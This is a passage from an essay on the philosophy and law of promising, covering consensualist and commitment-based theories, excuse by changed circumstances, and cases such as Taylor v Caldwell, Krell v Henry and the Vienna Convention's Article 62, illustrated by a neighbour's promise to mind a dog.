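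Commitmentarians can answer that paradigm cases restrain the interpreter, though these cases often allow several readings. Consensualists need interpreters too. Craswell points out that courts sometimes have to interpret creatively even to decide whether anyone made a binding promise. Still, an interpreter can nearly always find a purpose that covers the case, but may have to conclude that there was no agreement.

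### Nobody foresees every detail

The most serious objection to consensualism is that, applied strictly, it would leave most promises with little content. The neighbour promised two walks a day. Neither she nor the owner pictured Tuesday's rain, the locked park gate or the lead snapping. They hadn't thought about a six-dollar replacement lead any more than about a $900 operation. If her promise covers only what they both had in mind, she need not buy the lead, even if the dog then misses its walks.

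Business promises also leave terms unstated. In one of Craswell's examples, a seller promises to hand over her car for 5,000 dollars and then delivers a car that doesn't run. She never said that the car would run, what she would owe if she failed to deliver it, or what would excuse her.

Consensualists therefore have to let an agreement include more than the parties thought about, but not everything the other side might want. They have tried to do this with tacit assumptions, default rules and hypothetical consent.

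The idea of a *tacit assumption* owes much to the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. He describes an absent-minded professor who walks out of his office reading a book. The professor relies on the corridor having a floor, though he never considers that it might not. People can rely on something without thinking about it. The neighbour and the owner both assumed that she would replace a broken lead. If asked separately, they would have given the same answer at once.

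This answers the objection for ordinary promises, but it helps less with real surprises. The professor's assumption that there is a floor includes no plan for what to do if there isn't one. Suppose the neighbour and the owner both assumed that the dog would stay well. When it falls ill, their assumption proves false, but that does not settle what they should do next. The promise might extend to cover the clinic, lapse, or go on requiring two walks a day that the dog cannot manage.

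It is also hard to say afterwards which assumptions an agreement depended on. In an example of Bagchi's, Ann agrees to deliver widgets on 1 June to Bao, who has told her he will use them in his factory that month. Supply problems then raise the price of widgets and delay other parts Bao needs. He can't use the widgets until August, so he arranges to resell them at a profit. Ann fails to deliver. A court would probably award Bao damages, but Ann may feel that she only agreed to supply a factory. Bagchi explains that Ann consented to the whole deal on the basis of everything she believed at the time, without testing which beliefs mattered, so with hindsight almost any of them can look like a condition.

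### Consent to default rules

Barnett relies on default rules, which he compares to the margins in a word processor that stay as they are unless the user changes them. Under a rule that a seller guarantees her goods unless she states otherwise, a seller who knows the rule and says nothing has accepted the guarantee. In *The Sound of Silence*, Barnett (1992) uses this idea to reconcile consent with what lawyers used to call gap-filling. He finds a second act of consent where Fried sees a gap in the agreement, because the parties accept the law's rules along with their own terms.

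This is convincing for companies with lawyers. But many people sensibly don't learn the law, because advice would cost more than the risk is worth. For them, Barnett wants courts to choose the rule that an ordinary person would expect. A business that dislikes the rule can write a different one into its contracts, which warns its customers that something unusual applies. The two parties are then more likely to consent to the same thing.

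On this view, a commitment can require things its maker did not foresee. The silent seller accepts whatever rules the law supplies, even those she has never read, provided she could have found them out. She resembles Jiménez's citizen, who commits herself to laws that nobody has yet drafted, though Barnett would add that someone must give her access to the rules before she signs. Commitmentarians also allow unforeseen demands, which narrows the dispute, but Barnett requires a rule or a common expectation that the promisor could have discovered when making the promise.

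Sometimes the parties know of no legal rule and share no expectation. Few neighbours could name a legal rule about vets' bills. If nearly everyone in their town expects a dog-sitter to pay and claim the money back, the sitter's silence can reasonably count as accepting that. But if half the town expects this and half expects the owner to leave a credit card, it is hard to see what she accepts by staying silent. Barnett recognises that it is difficult to establish what silence conventionally means. Another contracts scholar, Steven Burton, doubted that valid consent could extend far enough beyond an agreement to justify every default rule that courts need. Barnett (1994), in *and Contractual Consent*, replied that Burton's theory was compatible with his own. That may be so, but when expectations are divided, a court still needs a reason for the rule it picks, and the parties' consent does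 not supply one.

### What they would have agreed

An interpreter can fill the remaining gaps with hypothetical consent, by asking what the parties would have agreed to if they had thought of the problem. Fried says that when actual intent is missing, a court can respect the parties' autonomy as far as possible by dividing the burdens as reasonable people would have.

The usual objection is that hypothetical consent is not consent. If a woman would have lent her car but nobody asked, someone who drives it away has taken it without permission. Bagchi gives the example of Gita, who runs a venue and rents twenty tables and a hundred chairs from Finn for an event. The government then limits events to fifty people, and Finn refuses to halve the order. American courts rarely excuse a party when events frustrate the purpose of a contract, so Gita would probably owe Finn his lost profit. A court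 might say that she bore the risk of a pandemic, but she never decided to bear it, and Bagchi thinks the consent Finn points to will seem unreal to her.

The question may also have no definite answer. If the owner had asked the neighbour beforehand to cover any operation, she might have refused to take the dog, set a limit of 200 dollars or told him to leave his credit card. An interpreter can avoid this problem by asking what *reasonable* neighbours would have agreed, but then the actual neighbours' wills no longer matter. The answer may be fair, and people may have good reason to follow it, but its authority then comes from its fairness, and Fried had already conceded that principles of fairness lie outside the promise.

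Hypothetical consent is more useful as evidence. If both parties would have given the same answer without hesitation, they had probably assumed it all along. Barnett allows it only this kind of subsidiary role. He has argued against the legal philosopher Jules Coleman that theories about what rational parties would have bargained for must come second to consent.

### Does knowing why promises bind tell anyone what they contain?

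All these replies look for the content of a promise in the will or the consent of the people who made it. Craswell thinks many theories of promising cannot supply that content, because they are meant to explain why people must do what they promised, whatever that is. But what was promised includes details such as whether the car must run, what the seller owes if she does not deliver, and which events excuse her. If the parties did not specify these details, a theory that works equally well for every possible promise gives no reason to prefer one version to another.

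Autonomy requires that people be free to replace a default rule with one they like better. They can do this whatever the default is, so autonomy does not determine which default to adopt. Craswell makes the same point about theories on which breaking a promise is wrong because it makes the promisor's earlier statement false. On these theories, a car seller must make her statement true, but someone first has to decide whether she stated that the car would run.

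He does not extend the argument to every theory. Someone who thinks promises bind because they make society more efficient can choose the most efficient default rules. Someone who follows Joseph Raz in valuing the relationships that promises create might choose the rules that best support them. Even a theory based on autonomy rules out the extremes, because an arrangement that excused the promisor whenever she no longer felt like performing would not be a promise.

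Craswell gives Fried and Barnett as examples of the mistake. He complains that Fried appeals to fairness for unforeseen accidents, to convenience for offers sent by post and to common expectations elsewhere, without ever explaining why the standard changes. He says Barnett tells courts to ignore secret intentions but doesn't tell them what to look at instead. *The Sound of Silence*, published three years later, partly answers this criticism. If courts choose default rules that ordinary people expect, the parties are more likely to agree on the same terms, so consent gives one reason to prefer some rules to others. That reason is much weaker where people's expectations differ.

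The argument also challenges consensualists' tendency to treat "silence means no obligation" as the natural starting point, since this is itself a default rule. In a town where dog-sitters had to pay for emergency treatment unless they said otherwise, a sitter would be as free as one anywhere else because she could opt out. Her autonomy therefore gives no reason to prefer the consensualists' narrower rule. A consensualist could appeal to fair notice, but Craswell observes that either of two opposite rules can provide it if people know in advance which one applies.

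Craswell's argument also raises a difficulty for commitmentarians. He argues that the principle of fidelity is compatible with any set of background rules, because those rules help define what a person must be faithful to. Rubenfeld's claim that commitments create obligations, while intentions do not, therefore cannot show that a given commitment covers an unforeseen demand. His theory of democracy doesn't help with a promise between neighbours, so a commitmentarian must appeal to something else in that case, perhaps the purpose of the favour or the value of being able to trust one's neighbours.

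A commitmentarian can openly extend a promise for the sake of neighbourly trust, since her view doesn't require the parties' agreement to supply all of the promise's content. A consensualist who did the same would give up his central claim. Craswell's argument therefore damages consensualism more on the question of what a promise covers. It affects both views equally on whether a promise continues to bind, because excuses are background rules too. Neither the neighbour's agreement nor her commitment settles whether a job interview frees her from the walk on day three.

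### One agreement, two memories of it

Bagchi doubts that a clear agreement will settle even the matters it covers, though consensualists might hope it would. She argues that people use the word "consent" in several ways and move between them without noticing. These uses differ, for example, in how long consent lasts. Permission to borrow a bicycle this afternoon does not extend to other afternoons, but a vow to care for someone "in sickness and in health" is meant to cover whatever happens. Bagchi points out that people would lose much of their power to shape an uncertain future if consent never outlasted surprises.

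The person who consents to an agreement also knows what she had in mind and what she overlooked, while the other party knows mostly what she said. According to Bagchi, each tends to adopt the idea of consent that fits what they know. She connects this with the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. She extends a similar pattern to moral judgments by analogy and through four invented cases, so her claim is a plausible hypothesis, not an experimental finding.

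In November 2019, Christopher Martorella agreed to buy a property in Massachusetts under a contract that did not make the purchase conditional on financing. The pandemic delayed his wife's mortgage application, and the sellers gave him three more weeks. Before the new date, she was hospitalized with COVID-19, and the sellers would not wait any longer unless he increased his deposit. He refused, could not complete the purchase, and lost more than $180,000. He had not thought he was promising to buy the property no matter what happened to his family. The sellers, who had only the contract to go by, thought he had promised exactly that, and the court agreed with them.

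The court reached a definite answer by considering few facts. Bagchi says contract law generally works this way, judging consent by what the parties communicated and largely ignoring what they privately had in mind. Barnett has good reasons for wanting it to. But consensualism is attractive largely because it is meant to protect people from demands they did not accept, and Martorella felt that he was facing one. Consensualists who rely more on public meaning to make agreements dependable will more often have to disappoint people like Martorella.

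### What the neighbour owes the dog

Suppose the dog has swallowed the fish hook. A consensualist can consider each possible demand separately and ask whether the neighbour and the owner both accepted it. He does not have to decide whether the neighbour agreed to look after the dog or only to walk and feed it.

She must ring a vet and take the dog to the clinic, because both of them took at least that much for granted, just as they assumed she would replace a broken lead. Whether she must spend the night in the waiting room is less certain, but if the clinic needs someone there and nobody else can go, that probably falls within what they assumed.

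Consensualists deny that she must pay the 900 dollars without being repaid. She did not agree to that, even if a generous neighbour would have. People who do favours for their neighbours do not ordinarily assume they are offering gifts of this size, and no familiar rule puts the cost on her.

The hardest case is whether she must put the bill on her credit card until the owner returns. If people in their circle would expect a sitter to do this, her silence can count as agreement. If they have no settled expectation, the promise does not require it, though she may still have to pay for another reason. On Fried's approach, she is at fault if she carelessly left her fishing tackle on the floor. Even if she did not, a decent person with money in the bank does not let an animal die over a loan of a few days. If she was not careless but refused to pay, she would fail the dog without breaking her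 promise to its owner. If she does pay, she can ask him for the 900 dollars when he returns, because she never agreed to bear that cost.

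## When does a change of circumstances free someone from a promise?

Now suppose that the dog is well and the neighbour's problem is the job interview on day three. The scope of her promise is clear, but she wants to know whether it still binds her, and she can't ask the owner, who is up a mountain. Most philosophers who have written about such cases would probably say she is free to go, but for different reasons, and the reason affects what she owes the owner when he gets back.

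### From Cicero to Sidgwick

In *De Officiis* (I.32), Cicero allows two exceptions to the duty to keep promises. A promise does not bind if keeping it would harm the promisee, or if it would do the promisor more harm than it would do the promisee good. His example is an advocate who has agreed to appear in court for a client, but whose son then falls dangerously ill. The advocate may stay with his son, and the client would misunderstand what duty requires if he complained of desertion.

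About a century later, Seneca stated a much broader rule in *On Benefits* (book IV, chapter 35). He says that he breaks faith by not keeping a promise only if everything is as it was when he made it. Otherwise, "any change makes me free to reconsider the entire case". Taken literally, this would free the neighbour if it rained. But his examples in chapter 39 are stricter. He will go out to supper in the cold because he promised to, but not in snow, and he will go to a betrothal feast with indigestion, but not with a fever. He says that all these promises carry an "implied exception". Evidently only serious changes count, although he gives no rule for recognising them.

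Seneca also considers how much is at stake. The Stoic philosopher Zeno had promised to lend someone 500 denarii, learned that the man's character was doubtful, and lent him the money anyway. Seneca thinks the sum was small enough to be worth losing to keep a promise, and that Zeno would have refused to lend more. His main subject is favours, which may explain why he is so lenient. A host loses very little when a guest stays at home because of snow, whereas the owner of the dog has gone up a mountain because he trusted his neighbour.

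In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas adopted this rule in his discussion of lying in the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, q. 110, a. 3, ad 5). He argued that someone who fails to keep a promise because circumstances have changed did not lie when she made it, since she said what she had in mind and took the circumstances for granted. She also does not break faith, because the conditions are no longer the same. Aquinas used this argument to defend St Paul, who had told the Corinthians that he would visit them and then did not.

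Henry Sidgwick was less confident in *Methods of Ethics*. In book III, chapter VI, section 8, he reports that some people think a promise binds whatever happens, while others think a considerable change in circumstances removes the obligation, perhaps because everyone understands promises to depend on things staying much the same. He objects that such an understanding "very much impairs the theoretical definiteness of the duty". A promisor who accepted it would often not know whether she was still bound.

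### Four explanations

Seneca and Aquinas suggest that the neighbour's promise carried an *unspoken condition*. She promised to look after the dog unless something important came up, and an interview is important, so she can go without breaking her promise. She owes no apology, and she need not pay for cleaning the carpet if the dog, alone all day, makes a mess of it. Nobody has to excuse her, because whether she may go depends only on what the promise meant. If she and the owner later disagree about that, neither has the final say. A consensualist can accept this explanation only if both of them took the exception for granted. The owner may well not have, given that he arranged to be out of reach for a week.

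Alternatively, the promise had no such exception, but the obligation has *lapsed*. If the owner had come home on day two, the neighbour would no longer have had to walk his dog. To explain such cases, Riedener and Schwind argue in *The Point of Promises* that anyone who makes a promise communicates, openly or by implication, a reason for doing the promised thing for the promisee's sake. They call this reason the point of the promise, and think the obligation disappears when the point does. In one of their examples, Leo promises his model of HMS Beagle to Karen, who collects wooden ships. She then loses interest, sells her collection, and wants the Beagle for kindling, so Leo no longer has to give it to her.

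The parties to a promise can exclude an ordinary unspoken condition by saying so, but Riedener and Schwind think nobody can exclude this one. Even a spouse who vows fidelity "no matter what" is free of the vow if her partner's affairs have made a relationship of trust impossible.

When an obligation lapses, the promisor owes no apology or compensation, so it matters who decides that a promise has lost its point. Sidgwick imagines promising to do something for A and then coming to believe that it will hurt A, while A disagrees. He must refuse if the promise was to give A poison, but he finds no clear answer in common sense for less extreme cases. Riedener and Schwind give priority to what the promisee could reasonably believe on the promisor's evidence. Suppose that Rose promises to help baptise Sam's daughter for the good of the child's soul, and then becomes an atheist. If Sam could know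 all her arguments and still reasonably believe in baptism, she must help. A promisor therefore can't free herself by deciding privately that a promise has become pointless. On this account, the interview does not free the neighbour, because the dog still needs its walk.

The interview might instead *outweigh* her obligation without ending it. She may then go, but doing so breaks her promise, so she should apologise to the owner and pay for the carpet. She has to decide whether to go because nobody else is there, but only the owner can forgive her for breaking the promise.

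Finally, one might hold that only the owner can free her, but that he *ought to release her*. Once he does, she breaks no promise by leaving, and she owes him thanks rather than an apology. Sidgwick thought that probably everyone would agree that the promisee ought to release the promisor when a change has made the effects of keeping a promise quite different from what the parties foresaw. He found it much harder to say how far the promisor is bound if the promisee refuses.

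The blog post *The Shortcomings of Legalistic Moral Philosophy Part Four* discusses nearly the same case, in which someone has promised to help a friend move house and is then invited to an interview on that day. It questions whether the friend *owes* a release, because friends do not make such claims against each other, and someone who had to insist on one would start to wonder whether they were friends at all. That may be true of how friends talk, but one can believe that a decent friend ought to grant the release without believing that anybody has a right to demand it, and the explanation needs only the first belief.

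Sidgwick considered cases like that of the dog's owner, where the promisee is dead or temporarily out of reach and so can't grant a release, even if keeping the promise would go against what both parties would now want. He says a promisor ordinarily pledges herself to certain means, not to the promisee's further aims, so she can't drop the means because she thinks they serve those aims badly. But when circumstances have changed materially and the parties can't revise the promise, he believes most people would tell her to do what the promisee would have intended. He adds that this makes the obligation very vague, because it is hard to infer what someone would want in a complicated new situation from what he wanted in the old one.

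The neighbour may know the owner well enough to guess what he would say. If he has often left the dog alone for a day to go to work, he would probably tell her to catch the train. Her guess does not release her from the promise, because hypothetical consent is not consent. She would still have to tell him afterwards what she did, and he could reply that he would have refused.

### Justified, but still a wrong

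Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, argues that people can wrong someone by doing the right thing and that this happens all the time, though some philosophers doubt it is possible. A father who has promised to meet a friend for lunch finds that his child will be left waiting at school unless he collects her. He must fail one of them, though neither would lose much.

Owens's argument depends on his account of obligation. If someone has an obligation to do something, doing it makes sense even if she sees nothing else to be said for it. The obligation also excludes certain considerations, so a conscientious person doesn't weigh them at all. If she breaches it, guilt is appropriate, and she can ask the person she wronged for forgiveness. Owens thinks all of this can remain true of a promise that one ought to break.

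The idea of exclusion explains why some changes free a promisor completely and others do not. Owens imagines that he has promised to go on holiday with a friend and is injured just before they leave. His promise does not exclude considerations of health, so if the injury alone justifies staying at home, the promise no longer binds him and he does not wrong his friend. But suppose the injury is slight and he has also had a more attractive invitation. The two together may justify staying at home, but he would still wrong his friend, because he would be acting partly on the appeal of the invitation, which his promise excluded.

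Whether the neighbour wrongs the owner therefore depends on whether her promise excluded career opportunities. Riedener and Schwind describe a woman who promises to meet someone for coffee and then receives a once-in-a-lifetime invitation to tea with the Queen. They think her promise rules out considering the pleasure of a solitary glass of wine, but not the Queen's tea. A job interview lies between the two. Owens gives examples of what promises exclude, but no general test. One could consider what the promisee stands to lose and whether he can protect himself. The dog's owner can do nothing from a mountain, whereas someone whose companion cancels coffee can go home. This is a reason to think the neighbour's promise excluded more than a promise to meet for coffee would, and that she wrongs him by going to the interview, even if she ought to go.

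Owens's example of a scarce drug is the hardest case for anyone who denies that breaking a promise can be justified and still be a wrong. Someone promises a life-saving drug to one group of patients, then learns that giving it to another group would save more lives. Even if she ought to save the larger number, she would still wish she had never made the promise, and she would want the first group's forgiveness as well as their understanding. If a flood had destroyed the drug, she would be just as sorry about the deaths but would not feel guilty of breaking her word. Owens infers that a moral reason for breaking a promise does not cancel the promise the way physical impossibility does.

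This is not a proof, because feelings of guilt can be mistaken. A critic could say that a kind person feels guilty for almost any harm she causes. Owens replies that he has examined several theories of why promises bind and found no clear reason in them to dismiss these feelings.

Owens also considers a man who has promised to drive the getaway car in a bank robbery but loses his nerve. His accomplices release him before he can let them down, and he is relieved that he will not have to break his promise. His relief suggests to Owens that even this promise bound him. The neighbour would surely be relieved too if the owner rang from a mountain hut and told her to go to her interview. Some of her relief might be at avoiding a quarrel, but if her obligation had already ended, his permission should have made no moral difference to her.

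Owens would probably disagree with Riedener and Schwind about Karen and the model ship. Owens thinks people value having control over others' obligations for its own sake, and that promises give them this control. If so, Karen might be entitled to hold Leo to his promise even though the ship is now useless to her. Riedener and Schwind think Leo is free to ignore her. Most people would side with Leo, but perhaps only because someone who burns a friend's handiwork has behaved badly in other ways.

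### What a broken promise still requires

A promisor who has missed one day often still owes more than an apology, and Riedener and Schwind explain why. They distinguish the original obligation from the secondary obligations that arise when someone has not fulfilled it. Secondary obligations depend on whether the promise can still serve its purpose. For example, Nathan promises his children that he will give up tobacco for the sake of his lungs, and then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He must apologise, and he must also not smoke again, because his lungs are still at risk. Melody promises her partner sexual fidelity and destroys the relationship with a long affair. She owes an apology and perhaps reparation, but she doesn't have to stay celibate after they separate, because there is no longer a relationship for her fidelity to protect.

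They connect this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's continuity thesis, according to which a secondary obligation exists to serve the reasons for the original one, as far as still possible. A secondary obligation can arise without any fault. If Norah has promised to return a book by Saturday and somebody steals it from her room, she has done nothing wrong. But if the thief gives it back to her on Sunday, she must return it to its owner then.

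The neighbour's promise was for the sake of the dog, so if she goes to her interview, she should put down food and water before she leaves and take the dog out when she gets back, however late it is. She must also walk it as usual on day four. Messaging the owner and buying him a bottle of wine would not replace any of this.

A substitute can sometimes fulfil the original promise. Riedener and Schwind describe Eve, who tells a friend that she will wear her red jacket so that he can find her in a crowd. If she lets him know in time, she can wear an equally conspicuous yellow coat instead. They allow a substitute only if it serves the promise's purpose at least as well and the promisee could not reasonably prefer the original. A dog walker whom the owner already employed and trusted might meet that standard, but a teenager from down the road probably would not, even though he would be much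 better than nobody.

This account of secondary obligations fits commitmentarianism well, since it derives particular duties from the promise's purpose. But a consensualist can accept much of it. She can say that the neighbour agreed to seven separate days and, after missing one, still owes the remaining four.

### Changing one's mind

The interview is an external event, but people's values can change too. Suppose that by day three the neighbour has read a book about animal rights, decided that nobody should keep pets, and come to find it distasteful to help someone who does.

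Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* (2018), argues that theorists of promising have undervalued changes in people's values. They usually say that promising increases people's autonomy by letting them create obligations when they choose. But it also allows their earlier values to override their present ones. Bagchi thinks that people have limited knowledge and reason imperfectly, so they should expect their values to be wrong in some respects and keep revising them. If they only carried out old decisions, they would be "mere vessels for a conception of the good authored by a former self". Rubenfeld regards holding oneself to an old decision as a form of freedom. Bagchi accepts that continuity matters to an agent, but thinks that revision matters for much the same reasons.

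The legal philosopher Dori Kimel tried to show that promising takes away little of this freedom, because promisors can limit their promises in advance and promisees often have a duty to release them. Bagchi finds neither point sufficient. A promisor who has no doubts will not think of adding a limit, and someone who promises to fetch a friend from the airport "unless I come to decide that you are not worth the trouble" has promised almost nothing. A duty to release normally responds to new facts about the world, so it would seldom cover a promisor who has simply come to value other things, least of all one who no longer wants anything to do with the promisee.

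She does not conclude that a change of mind ends a promise. In her view, people must not renounce commitments if that would harm others, and she admits that the value of changing one's mind conflicts with the principle that promises bind. Those who care most about being free to change can make fewer promises or limit them to small matters. Her practical proposals concern contract law, because few people in a market economy can avoid making contracts.

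There is a good reason not to go further than she does. The owner needed the promise for days when his neighbour would rather not walk the dog. If a new preference were enough to end her obligation, the obligation would end just when the promise was useful to him. New convictions about pets don't free her either, because the dog will still be hungry and she can refuse the next time he asks. But people can want protection against each other's temptations and second thoughts without wanting their friends to keep every promise, however great the burden.

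### When the price goes up

Often the only change is that keeping the promise has become more of a burden. Cicero's second exception would free the neighbour whenever keeping her promise harmed her more than it helped the owner. Suppose the walk is worth 40 dollars to him, and somebody offers her 60 dollars for that hour. If losing the 60 dollars counts as harm, she may leave the dog indoors. But someone who had promised nothing could have compared the same two sums and reached the same decision, so the promise would have made no difference.

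Sidgwick reports a stricter standard. Few people think a promise isn't binding because it was foolish and burdens the promisor out of proportion to the good it does. But when the sacrifice is *very* disproportionate, many conscientious people would think the promise "ought rather to be broken than kept". Missing a routine interview, which the firm might be willing to move, would not be a large enough sacrifice. Missing the last realistic chance of work after two years of unemployment probably would be, if the dog is healthy and can manage for a day. If the dog is diabetic and needs an injection at noon, the neighbour should stay even then.

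So having more to lose by keeping a promise can by itself justify breaking it, but less plausibly cancels the obligation. If the obligation lapsed, the neighbour would keep the benefit of her interview and the owner would bear the damage, even though the change was in her life, not his. If it persists, she can still go and then compensate him for the damage. An opportunity that justifies her going will usually be worth more to her than the cost of the carpet. The same argument would apply to a company that drops a pledge because competition has made it expensive, although courts have their own tests for contracts.

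### Changes that the promisor foresaw or caused

The neighbour who promised without mentioning that she had already applied for the job can hardly rely on a shared understanding that important events would excuse her, because only she knew that one was likely. The owner also has less reason to release her, since she could have warned him while there was still time to book a kennel. But the interview matters as much to her as it would if a recruiter had rung unexpectedly, so if it would outweigh the promise in that case, it may do so here too. Her silence gives her more to apologise for and a stronger duty to put things right.

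According to Owens, the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson held that people can be guilty whatever they do only if they are at fault for being in that position. For example, a man who knowingly borrows more than he can repay will wrong one of his creditors whichever debt he pays. Owens agrees about the borrower, but thinks that blameless people can also face conflicting obligations, like the woman with the drug, who had no idea that the second group of patients existed. If he is right, a promisor who neither foresaw nor caused the change may still have something to be forgiven for.

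Foresight makes less difference where the promise has lost its point. In another of Riedener and Schwind's examples, Alice promises to meet Brandon for a drink at eight, knowing that a curfew begins a minute later. She need not turn up, since she would have to go home at once, but she must warn him and may owe him something for deliberately misleading him. A promisor can even destroy the point of a promise herself, as Melody does by having an affair. Her fault does not restore her duty of fidelity, but she has a lot to apologise for.

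Suppose, lastly, that the firm had offered the neighbour a choice between day three and the following Monday, and she had picked day three because the trains were cheaper. The interview is just as important, but she could have attended it on Monday and kept her promise. Its importance therefore doesn't excuse her for leaving the dog, and the only excuse she can offer is the cheaper fare.

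## How do courts treat obligations that nobody foresaw?

Unlike philosophers, who can leave open whether the neighbour may go to her interview, judges have to decide who pays. Most of the leading cases concern persistence, because the party in court usually wants to escape something it plainly agreed to do. In both kinds of case, judges tend to explain their decisions by what the parties intended, even when they admit the parties never thought about the matter.

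### The music hall and the coronation

English judges traditionally held that someone who promised something without qualification had to do it or pay damages, even if an unforeseen accident made it impossible.

In May 1861, Taylor hired the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall from Caldwell for four days that summer, at 100 pounds a day, to put on concerts and fêtes. The hall burnt down before the first concert, and nobody was at fault. Taylor sued for the money he had spent on advertising and preparations. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), the Court of Queen's Bench decided that Caldwell owed Taylor nothing and that Taylor owed no rent.

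Mr Justice Blackburn, who gave the judgment, conceded that the parties "had not present to their minds the possibility of such a disaster". He kept the old rule for absolute promises but denied that this promise was absolute. Both sides must have known from the start that the concerts could not happen without the hall, so he read into their contract a condition that the hall would still exist. He found similar conditions in older law. A father who guaranteed that his son would serve a seven-year apprenticeship owed nothing if the boy died. A man who had promised to return a horse did not have to pay when it fell sick and died, although a ferryman had to pay for a horse that drowned because he had overloaded the boat.

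Blackburn defended the condition by saying that people who make such contracts would generally want it if someone raised the matter. This appeal to hypothetical consent is convincing about the concerts, since nobody would insist on giving one in a ruin, but less convincing about the money. Taylor might well have asked Caldwell to share his printing costs if the hall burnt down, and Caldwell might have refused. The court left each side with its own losses, which is a reasonable rule but doesn't follow from anything the two men would obviously have agreed to.

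Forty years later, English judges extended the idea to a case in which nothing had burnt down. In June 1902, C. S. Henry saw a notice in Pall Mall advertising windows with a view of Edward VII's coronation processions. He agreed to pay 75 pounds for the use of Paul Krell's flat in the daytime on 26 and 27 June, and sent 25 pounds as a deposit. The King then fell seriously ill, and the processions did not take place. The flat was still available, and the letters that made up the contract had never mentioned the coronation. Even so, in *Krell v. Henry* (1903), the Court of Appeal held that Henry need not pay the other 50 pounds. (He had dropped his claim for the deposit, so Krell kept 25 pounds for two days' view of an ordinary street.)

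Lawyers call this frustration of purpose. Lord Justice Vaughan Williams asked what the foundation of the contract was, whether something had prevented its performance, and whether the parties could reasonably have had that event in mind. He thought the procession was the foundation for both men, because Krell was offering a view of it and Henry was paying for one.

He contrasted this with a man who hires a cab to Epsom on Derby Day at a suitably high price, and who must still pay if the race is cancelled. The cabman probably knew the man was going for the Derby, but any other cab would have done as well, and the man could have insisted on being driven to Epsom anyway. So one party's purpose does not become a condition of the contract just because the other party knows it. The rented tables in Bagchi's example are more like the cab than the flat, which may be why Gita would probably have to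 pay for all of them.

A consensualist can accept most of this. The excuse depends on an assumption both parties shared, much like the professor's assumption that the corridor has a floor. But the result depends heavily on how the judge describes the contract. Henry could still have had the rooms if the contract was for rooms, but Krell had nothing left to provide if it was for a view of the procession. Vaughan Williams offered no general method for choosing between these descriptions and said that each case must depend on its own circumstances.

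### Why a rise in cost seldom excuses

American law has a separate test for sales of goods in section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted. The section appears in New York law as the New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions* (2014). It protects a seller who can't deliver because some event has made performance impracticable, provided the contract rested on the basic assumption that the event would not happen.

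"Impracticable" is only slightly weaker than "impossible". The official comment, reproduced in the D.C. Council's *§ 28:2-615*, lists war, embargo, local crop failure and the unforeseen closure of a major source of supply as events that may excuse a seller if they cut off his supplies or make them much more expensive. Higher costs alone do not excuse him unless they result from an unforeseen event that alters the essential nature of what he has to do. A rise or collapse in the market does not excuse him either, because businesses make fixed-price contracts to cover that risk.

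Maple Farms had agreed to supply a school district with milk at a fixed price when the cost of raw milk rose by 23 per cent. According to LexPlug's *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City School District*, the judge thought that an experienced business could have foreseen such a rise, and that Maple Farms had taken the risk by signing without a clause to adjust the price. His judgment, the New York Supreme Court's *Maple Farms, Inc. v. City Sch. Dist* (1974), quotes an older Californian case that shows how extreme a cost must be to excuse a party from a contract. Builders had agreed to take all the gravel they needed from a particular piece of land, but much of the gravel lay under water and would have cost at least ten times the usual amount to extract. The Californian court treated this as if there were no gravel at all.

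The main reason for this strictness is consensualist. A buyer who agrees to a fixed price is paying for certainty. Maple Farms would have kept the difference if raw milk had become cheaper, so it could hardly pass the loss to the school district when milk became more expensive. On this reasoning, the contract had already dealt with rising costs by fixing the price.

Sellers also know their own costs far better than anyone else, and can blame events for the results of their own decisions. In *Iowa Elec. Light and Power Co. v. Atlas Corp* (N.D. Iowa 1978), a federal judge accepted that Atlas, a uranium producer, had suffered burdensome cost increases, many of them unforeseen. But Atlas lost because it had not proved how much of the increase was unforeseeable and how much it had caused itself.

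The comment in the D.C. Council's text also rules out the excuse when the parties could foresee the trouble clearly enough for it to count as an ordinary business risk. Commercial law generally treats a seller's silence about a foreseeable shortage as accepting the risk, whereas silence about an elderly dog's weak heart can mean several things. This reading of silence, like Barnett's default rules, is easier to justify for companies than for neighbours.

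An excused seller may still owe something. If a crop partly fails, he must deliver what he can and divide it fairly among his customers. If his only supplier fails to deliver, he must hand the buyer his own claims against that supplier, up to the buyer's share. The drafters wanted judges to adjust a contract where "excuse" and "no excuse" would both be unjust. The seller's remaining duties resemble Riedener and Schwind's secondary obligations.

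### When a state may withdraw from a treaty

Treaties often last much longer than supply contracts, and a state that wants to leave one may deny that any court has jurisdiction over it. Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. Article 62 allows an exception when circumstances have changed fundamentally.

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts within the United Nations, drafted the article. Lawyers had usually defended the exception as Blackburn defended his, by claiming that every perpetual treaty contained a tacit condition that circumstances would stay much the same. The Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) reject this as a fiction, because in most cases the parties had given no thought to a change of circumstances and would probably have provided for it differently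 if they had. The Commission also thought the fiction encouraged subjective interpretations and abuse. It preferred an objective rule of law, based on equity and justice, that didn't depend on the parties' tacit agreement.

Consent still matters to the conditions a state has to meet:

- *An unforeseen, fundamental change.* The change must affect circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty, and they must not have foreseen it.
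- *An essential basis of consent.* The parties must have agreed to be bound because those circumstances existed. Upheavals elsewhere count only if they alter such a circumstance.
- *A radical transformation of what remains to be done.* It is not enough that a state would no longer sign the treaty. The change must have radically transformed the obligations it still has to perform.
- *No reliance on one's own breach.* A state cannot use a change that it brought about by breaking the treaty, or by breaking another international obligation that it owed to a party to the treaty.

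Treaties that establish boundaries are outside the exception altogether, because the Commission feared that reopening them would cause dangerous friction.

Some members of the Commission wanted to add that a government's change of policy could never be an excuse. Others thought this went too far, and cited an alliance that has become unacceptable to both sides because one of them has changed its political alignment. The Commission left the rule out because it believed the other conditions would prevent abuse. It expected few states to need the exception, and thought its main use might be to push a stubborn treaty partner towards a compromise.

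The rule about one's own breach is narrower than the moral principle it resembles. The neighbour who chose day three for her interview because the train was cheaper caused her own difficulty, but she broke no obligation by choosing that date. This rule would not apply to a state in a similar position, though the state would still have to meet the other conditions.

#### Iceland's fishing limits

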